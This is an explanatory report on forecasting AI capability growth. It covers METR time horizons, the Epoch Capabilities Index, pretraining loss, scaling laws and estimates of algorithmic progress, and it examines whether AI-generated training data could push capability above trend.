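# Trends in AI capability growth, and whether self-generated training data would speed them up

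## Capability curves and the argument for acceleration

A capability curve plots a measure of what AI systems can do, such as a test score or the length of the tasks they can finish, against time or the resources used to build them. Forecasters fit these curves to past systems and extend them to estimate what later ones will be able to do. This assumes that whatever has driven progress so far will continue to drive it at about the same pace.

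One argument for acceleration is that AI models now produce some of the material developers use to train the next models. Better models should produce better material, which should in turn produce better models, so capability might rise above trend, meaning faster than it would if the existing curve continued. This argument combines several separate claims, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

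### How developers train a model

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models. Each is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units. The adjustable strengths of the connections between these units are called parameters, or weights, and large models have from billions to more than a trillion of them. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones.

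Training starts with pretraining, in which the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers track it through the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one tenth. The pretraining loss is the average of these values, so lower is better.

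Pretraining produces a model that continues text well but follows instructions poorly, so developers refine it in post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to high scores. Sometimes the score reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish good outputs from bad, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Post-training used to take less compute than pretraining. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might develop beyond human level written mostly at Google DeepMind, reports that the stages after general pretraining have begun to match and overtake it in compute use.

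Using more compute after training also improves performance. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can have a model attempt one problem many times and keep the best attempt. An AI agent is a model combined with software that gives it tools and memory, so it can pursue a goal over many steps.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), tracks scores on MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, which covers subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for guessing, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores stall near 93%. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones.

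### Three shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor keeps rising. The usual example is hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate is proportional to the current size. The quantities below all start at 10 and reach 12 after one year.

| Year | Linear: add 2 a year | Exponential: multiply by 1.2 a year | Hyperbolic: 60 ÷ (6 − year) |
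|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 14.4 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 18 | 20.7 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 24.9 | 60 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.9 | no finite value |

In year 2 the three quantities are so close that a noisy measurement could not tell them apart. By year 5 the hyperbolic one is three times the linear one. The hyperbolic quantity takes three years to go from 10 to 20, eighteen months to go from 20 to 40, and nine months to go from 40 to 80. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, until the formula breaks down at year 6. Real systems do not reach that point. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions usually lower the growth rate long before then, producing an S-shaped curve whose early part can look like either kind of runaway growth.

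Most charts of AI progress use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 20 to 40. A quantity that grows by the same factor each year rises by the same distance each year, so its graph is a straight line. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year follows y = 10 × 1.2^t. Taking logarithms gives log y = log 10 + t × log 1.2, a line with slope log 1.2. On the same axis, linear growth flattens out and hyperbolic growth bends upward.

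The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley, which estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Lee lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On a linear axis that reaches 12 hours, the first two points would be barely above zero. On a logarithmic axis, the successive increases, by factors of 8, 10, 4.5 and 4, look similar in size.

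"Acceleration" on such a chart can mean a one-time gain, which lifts the line without changing its slope; a lasting rise in the growth rate, which makes the line steeper but keeps it straight; or hyperbolic growth, in which the line keeps getting steeper. All three put capability above trend, but they lead to very different forecasts a few years out.

### Why forecasters extend trends

Ideally a forecaster would work out future abilities from a theory of how models acquire them. Researchers have part of one. Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

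L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. More parameters shrink the middle term, and more data shrinks the last one. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would roughly halve the middle term. Adding parameters or data cannot bring the loss below e.

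Scaling laws for a model's loss do not reliably predict the abilities that make it useful. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sorts tasks by how performance changes as models scale up. Performance improves predictably on some tasks, but on others it worsens, rises and falls, varies erratically or follows no trend, and realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental setup can alter the pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had already described the hardest case for prediction, in which larger models have an ability that smaller models lack. It calls such abilities emergent, and nobody could have predicted them simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

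Smooth progress can look sudden when tasks are scored only as pass or fail. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake means failure. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such tasks. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Part of the surprise therefore comes from the scoring rule, and a score that gave credit for each step would have shown steady improvement. But even with carefully built metrics, extrapolating performance on tasks remains a challenge, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, and that they disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

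So forecasters rely instead on trends they can observe but can't fully explain. Lee, for example, calculates that if time horizons keep doubling every six or seven months, models should handle 40-hour tasks some time in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. The calculation needs only a starting point and a doubling time, so it can be done without knowing what a model must learn to work for a month.

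*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighboring domains, with Moore's law for computer chips as its example. The review also notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. This limitation matters here because a process in which AI improves AI might barely show in the historical record before it became important. Genewein and colleagues see no historical precedent for fitting a forecast of such a process, so anyone who thinks it will change the trend has to argue from how it works.

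### The argument in five premises

AI can contribute to better AI in more than one way, and discussions often run the ways together. A model can write code and run experiments for the people who design its successor. It can also produce text, solutions and records of its own attempts that the successor trains on. Genewein and colleagues treat these as distinct mechanisms, and either could work while the other failed. The argument below is about training data:

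1. With search or a verifier, a model can make training data better than its own unaided output.
2. The gains repeat, round after round.
3. The gains reach abilities whose results are hard to check.
4. The gains come on top of the existing trend.
5. Shortages of compute and the time that experiments take do not choke the process.

If all five hold, capability rises above trend across a wide range of work.

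Premise 1 deals with how a model could learn anything from itself. Developers often train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This requires a stronger model to already exist, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it cannot directly advance the frontier. The proposed alternative is to give a model extra time to search or reason, keep the improved results, and train the model to produce them without the extra time. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go through a cycle of this kind.

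Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay mainly about automated AI research that treats data as one of its inputs, gives another reason to accept premise 1. It argues that constructing a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving the problem. This matters most once models surpass the best human experts. Until then, developers can pay specialists to write demonstrations, or they can build exercises from existing software. Beyond that level, there is no better human work to learn from, so AI has to create the better data from scratch.

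Premise 1 alone implies a single rise in the trend line. Premise 2 implies a series of rises, because each improved model generates the data for the next round. A series of rises is not necessarily an acceleration, since each could be smaller than the last. The strong form of the premise is compounding, in which each round makes the next gain larger or quicker. Forethought accepts that data above the human level will be harder to produce, but argues that this slows every stage by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, and each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, which still get shorter.

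Shared learning between agents is meant to strengthen premise 2. An agent learning alone in a small, unchanging world tends to settle into habits, and its behavior then generates nothing new to learn from. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) propose adding other agents. When one agent finds a better strategy, it changes the situation the others face, and their responses change its situation in turn, so the agents keep generating new data. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call the hoped-for result compounding innovation, modeled on human culture, and present it as a goal that multi-agent algorithms had not yet reached.

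Premise 3 concerns breadth. A chess program can detect a win, and a test suite can reject a faulty program within seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy or a choice of research topic was good, if that ever becomes clear. Someone could therefore accept the first two premises for mathematics and code and still expect ordinary progress elsewhere. A general acceleration requires either that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, or that models become able to judge results well enough to serve as verifiers where no mechanical check exists.

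Premise 4 depends on how much the capability curves already include. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI already creates or curates better training data for its successors. If so, recent points on the curves reflect some of the benefit, and adding it to the trend would count it twice. The loops might also work well while the curve stays straight, because they could be making up for a decline in some other source of progress. Forethought describes something similar in 2025, when a shortage of high-quality internet text held progress back but new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for it, and the overall pace held. Capability will rise above trend only if the loops add more than the curve already includes and more than other sources lose.

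The last premise is about physical inputs. Long searches and thousands of discarded attempts use chips that could be training or serving models, and testing whether a new batch of data helps requires training a model on it and waiting for the result. Forethought treats compute as a separate bottleneck from data, and a potentially more serious one. Some improvements in training methods have their full effect only in larger training runs, so slow growth in the supply of compute could also slow progress in the methods, perhaps enough to stop the acceleration.

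## What a capability curve measures

A forecast that capability will rise above trend depends on which measure of capability the forecaster uses. Three measures are in wide use. METR's time horizon measures the tasks a model can do by how long they take humans, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, and pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Newer models usually do better on all three, but the measures are much less consistent on how much better, and they sometimes rank two models in opposite orders.

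### Time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

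An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to that decline:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h and β are the numbers METR adjusts to fit the agent's results. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

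METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, its 80% horizon is about 2 hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 4.5 hours with a slope of 1.2. The 80% figure comes from the same two fitted numbers, so it is not a separate measurement of reliability. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) pointed out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a similar oddity with short tasks. Editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter.

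A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

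The measure's main limitation is that it doesn't capture ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times know as little about the project as a new hire would. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

The human timings are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor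 doesn't change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can make steady progress look uneven. Suppose capability rises in equal steps from −1 to 2, and a model's score is σ(capability − difficulty).

| Capability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 0 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 3 |
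|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |

Both columns cover the same models. On the easier benchmark the gains are 23, 23 and 15 points, so progress seems to be slowing, but on the harder one they are 3, 7 and 15 points, so it seems to be speeding up.

ECI runs this calculation backwards, from scores to capability. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

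score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The slope is 1 in the table above. On a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0, the same four models would score 12, 50, 88 and 98%. A steeper slope gives models of similar ability more clearly different scores, but scores soon approach 100% as capability grows.

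Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place the benchmarks on a single scale. The strongest model in the table scores 88% on one benchmark and 27% on the other, so the second benchmark is three units harder than the first. If a later model is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 50%, its capability must be 3, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easier one. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

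The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Epoch later rescaled the index, and GPT-5 now scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, calling a model that scores 150 "50% more capable" than one that scores 100 makes no sense.

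Anthropic computes its own version, which this report calls AECI. According to the reference notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines Anthropic's internal benchmarks with external ones. The two versions give similar results. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 score 142.7 and 147.1 on Epoch's index, and 142.5 and 149 on AECI.

Any such index also reduces a model's strengths and weaknesses to one number. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Two models with equal scores may therefore be good at different things, and adding several coding benchmarks to the index would favor the better coder.

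### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss requires no tasks and no human timings. For a held-out text of T tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second and so on, the formula is:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which becomes tiny for long passages. If a model gives each token a probability of 40%, a passage of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 10^398. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and dividing by T gives an average per token. Logarithms also make equal ratios count equally. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 2% lowers its loss by 0.69, and so does raising it from 50% to 100%.

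Some developers instead report perplexity, which is e^L. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text. A good coding scheme uses one bit for a token to which the model gave a probability of one half and three bits for a token to which it gave one eighth, so better prediction produces a shorter file.

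Developers record the loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect what the model then learns about reasoning at length, using tools or checking its own work.

Loss also depends on the text it is measured on and on how the developer splits that text into tokens, so one company's loss can't be compared with another's. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models. It measured them on a fixed set of material from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then began to fall quickly in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Yet over the two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from minutes to hours.

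### Where the measures disagree

Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in December 2026 by setting pretraining loss beside AECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
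| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their index scores span 22 points. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, all from Anthropic, show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses and AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3 on the index.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A low loss is evidence of broad knowledge and skill, but it doesn't indicate how much the developer will add later. Developers can also shift the loss without improving the model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists changing the training setup and the evaluation format among the ways to do this.

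Many proposed loops for self-generated training data work through reinforcement learning. Such a loop could raise time horizons and index scores for years while the loss curve stayed flat. A loop that produced better pretraining text could affect all three measures. A forecaster who tracked only the loss might miss improvements from reinforcement learning, and one who tracked only time horizons and index scores could not tell which kind of loop caused the gains.

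### When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks

The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so scores near the top carry little information. On the ECI formula, going from 50% to 52% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 takes a capability gain of 0.08. Going from 95% to 97% takes 0.53, more than six times as much. A few faulty questions or lucky guesses near the ceiling can therefore change the capability estimate a lot. Scores near zero have the same problem. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet scored well on them.

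In 2026, models neared the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, so the estimate could not show whether the model was on trend or far ahead of it.

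In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For a model in that range, METR can establish a lower bound of about 16 hours but can't reliably estimate how far above it the model is. Later models could be much better and still look similar on the chart.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports METR's newest results and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.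 Adding longer tasks can raise the limit of what METR can measure for a while, but each extension is harder to build because timing a task requires someone to spend days or weeks on it.

### Whether any scale has equal steps

Lewis argues that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Better tasks would not remove this objection. A forecaster needs such a scale to say that progress is exponential, or that one release was a bigger leap than another. Temperature has one. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The existing measures of AI capability can usually put models in the right order, but the sizes of the gaps between them depend on which measure is used.

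Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the model's capability on their original scale.

| Model | Capability (C) | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

The step from o1 to GPT-5 is about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to o1 on the capability scale, but about three times as large in minutes of human work. Linear growth in the middle column corresponds to exponential growth in the last one, so whether AI is improving exponentially depends on the measure.

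Lewis thinks it would be a mistake to treat hours as the true measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that horizons may grow exponentially even if models improve by equal steps in difficulty, because each step tends to multiply the time a person needs.

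The gaps between models on the index depend on the logistic function, which Ho and colleagues chose largely for simplicity, and on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and slope. Lewis notes that other functions can fit the scores just as well. Without the assumption of a shared shape, the data determine little beyond the order of the models.

Measures built in different ways largely agree, which would be surprising if the spacing of models were an accident of one method. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula above on about 60% of the models that had both kinds of score and tested it on the rest, where capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI also finds that progress sped up during 2024 on both ECI and METR's measure.

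Lewis doubts that ECI and METR's time horizon are independent. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so a good straight-line fit between two such measures is easier to get than it looks. He also suggests that the apparent acceleration in both has a shared cause. In 2024 developers turned to reasoning models, and researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's suite has a similar change where short software actions give way to longer tasks. Steady progress could therefore look like acceleration on both charts once models reached the tests that separate them more sharply. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Kaplan's figures are a further problem for the reply, because the agreement between ECI and time horizon does not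 extend to pretraining loss.

A better reply is that some scales predict held-out results better than others, so the choice among them is not purely a matter of taste. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian's revised scale predicted held-out results better than the original did. This supports Lewis on one point, since equal multiples of human time were not equal steps in difficulty for the models, but it also shows that data can correct a scale's intervals.

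Such a correction makes the scale better at predicting success on METR's tasks, but forecasters usually care about performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that top its index. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% time horizons inferred from ECI were 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found for work inside their companies. A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing the growth rate, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that progress on real work is slower than the benchmark trend suggests.

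Some forecasts can be checked regardless of how the axis is scaled, because stretching or squeezing it does not change the order of the models or the date on which one first passes a fixed mark, such as completing half of a given set of 40-hour tasks. The forecaster still has to choose a scale to extend the trend line to that date, but checking the result does not require deciding how much "more capable" the model has become. A forecast of "above trend" growth can be tested in the same way if the forecaster names the measure and the mark in advance, and the suite still has tasks hard enough to show when a model reaches that mark.

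## Compute, data and algorithmic progress as sources of growth

Capability curves show how fast models improve. To explain that growth, forecasters divide it among training compute, training data and the algorithms that use both to produce a capable model. If they know how much each has contributed, they can estimate how the curve would change if one of them slowed down or sped up. Self-generated data would count as an improvement in data, so its effect depends on how much past progress came from better data and how long developers can keep finding better data elsewhere.

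### What the scaling law predicts

The loss formula introduced earlier comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, varying the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and fitted the constants to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to train a larger model on less text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, with 0.052 from the parameter term and 0.251 from the data term, so Gopher had too little text for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with a similar amount of compute, a quarter of the parameters and more than four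 times the text. The parameter term rises to 0.083 and the data term falls to 0.163, for a loss of 1.94, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most benchmarks. From this result, developers adopted a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Returns to compute diminish as training runs grow. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and text, would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.86. Another tenfold increase would lower it only to 1.81.

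The law does not predict scores on particular tasks or the effects of reinforcement learning, and it treats every token as equally useful. Its constants also change with a better architecture or cleaner text, so the 2022 fit can't predict the loss of a model built with 2026 methods. To predict that, forecasters need a separate estimate of how fast the methods improve.

### One year of effective compute

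Effective compute combines the gains from larger training runs and better methods into one measure. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a researcher who worked on some of the estimates below, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If new methods match an old model's performance with a sixth of the compute, a new run of 10^25 operations counts as 6 × 10^25 operations of effective compute.

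Ho and colleagues provide most of the numbers for a year's accounting. They relate a model's capability on their benchmark scale to F, the number of operations in its training:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The central estimate of k is 0.168, so doubling the compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12. Frontier models gained about 0.55 a year, of which about 0.30 came from the rise in b. The remaining 0.25 is what 4.5 times as much compute would add. This is consistent with Epoch AI's long-standing estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year.

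| Source | Growth in one year | Capability added | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | × 4.5 | 0.25 | 46% |
| Algorithmic progress, including better data | × 5.9 | 0.30 | 54% |
| Effective compute | × 26 | 0.55 | 100% |

The capability gains from compute and better methods add together, even though their growth factors multiply. A developer who goes from 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25 operations over the year gets a result that would have taken about 2.6 × 10^26 operations with the old methods. With no growth in compute, better methods would have delivered a little over half the usual gain.

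Because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, speeding up its growth takes much larger efficiency gains. If self-generated data doubled the yearly efficiency gain from about 6-fold to about 12-fold, capability would rise by 0.67 a year instead of 0.55, about a fifth faster. Doubling the original pace of 0.55 a year, with compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, would take an efficiency gain of about 155-fold a year.

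### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues had little data to estimate. They needed groups of models that shared a recipe and differed only in compute, and had enough data for only three, all from Meta's Llama series. The first two groups gave values of 0.18 and 0.20, but Llama 3.1 gave 0.12. A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. The three values imply algorithmic progress of 5×, 4× and 20× a year, or anywhere from 1× to 50× with statistical error included. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

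An earlier paper led by Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used pretraining loss instead of benchmark scores. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year on average. It expresses the value of an invention as a compute-equivalent gain, where an invention that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2. The paper estimates a gain of 7.2 for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A gain of 7.2 is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

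That model assumed all developers were equally good at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

A simpler method is to pick a level of capability and track how much compute models have used to reach it. Few models are at any one level, so the estimates can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Epoch AI's list also includes an estimate by Scher (2025) using this method and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) using a statistical model.

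| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of loss | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability against compute | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Compute needed for a fixed capability | 20× (overall guess; the median estimate was 16×) | 2× to 200× |

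None of these fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Epoch AI's list puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on two benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. Developers also train with popular benchmarks in mind, which would make progress look faster than it is on other work. Allowing for all this, the essay's author guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than severalfold a year.

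### Gains that appear only at large scale

Algorithmic progress of tenfold a year would compound to roughly a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain a gain that large. One possible explanation is that some inventions help more in larger training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. With the amounts of compute common in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. Changing the training algorithm, by contrast, gave about the same gain at every scale they tried.

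Most of the improvement they traced came from the move to transformers and from Chinchilla's new balance between parameters and training text, and the value of both changes depends on scale. They estimated the total gain at about 2.2 times a year for training runs of around 10^23 operations. But their own experiments stopped at 10^18, so this estimate extrapolates from a fitted line across five orders of magnitude.

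Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. A developer moving from the smaller run to the larger would see efficiency more than triple without inventing anything.

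In the accounting above, Ho and colleagues assume that a gain in efficiency is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test the alternative. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the growth attributed to algorithms in the table would disappear without growth in compute. Davidson argues that the distortion is probably small in companies' internal figures, because he expects companies to measure progress every few months, too short a time for their training runs to grow much.

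### Better data or better models

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages but now use heavily filtered, often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. But Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, in reinforcement learning and newer architectures and training methods.

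Data gains from distillation can be large, but they can also be misleading. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so DistilBERT appears to be a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because the compute used to train its teacher is left out. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data for this reason.

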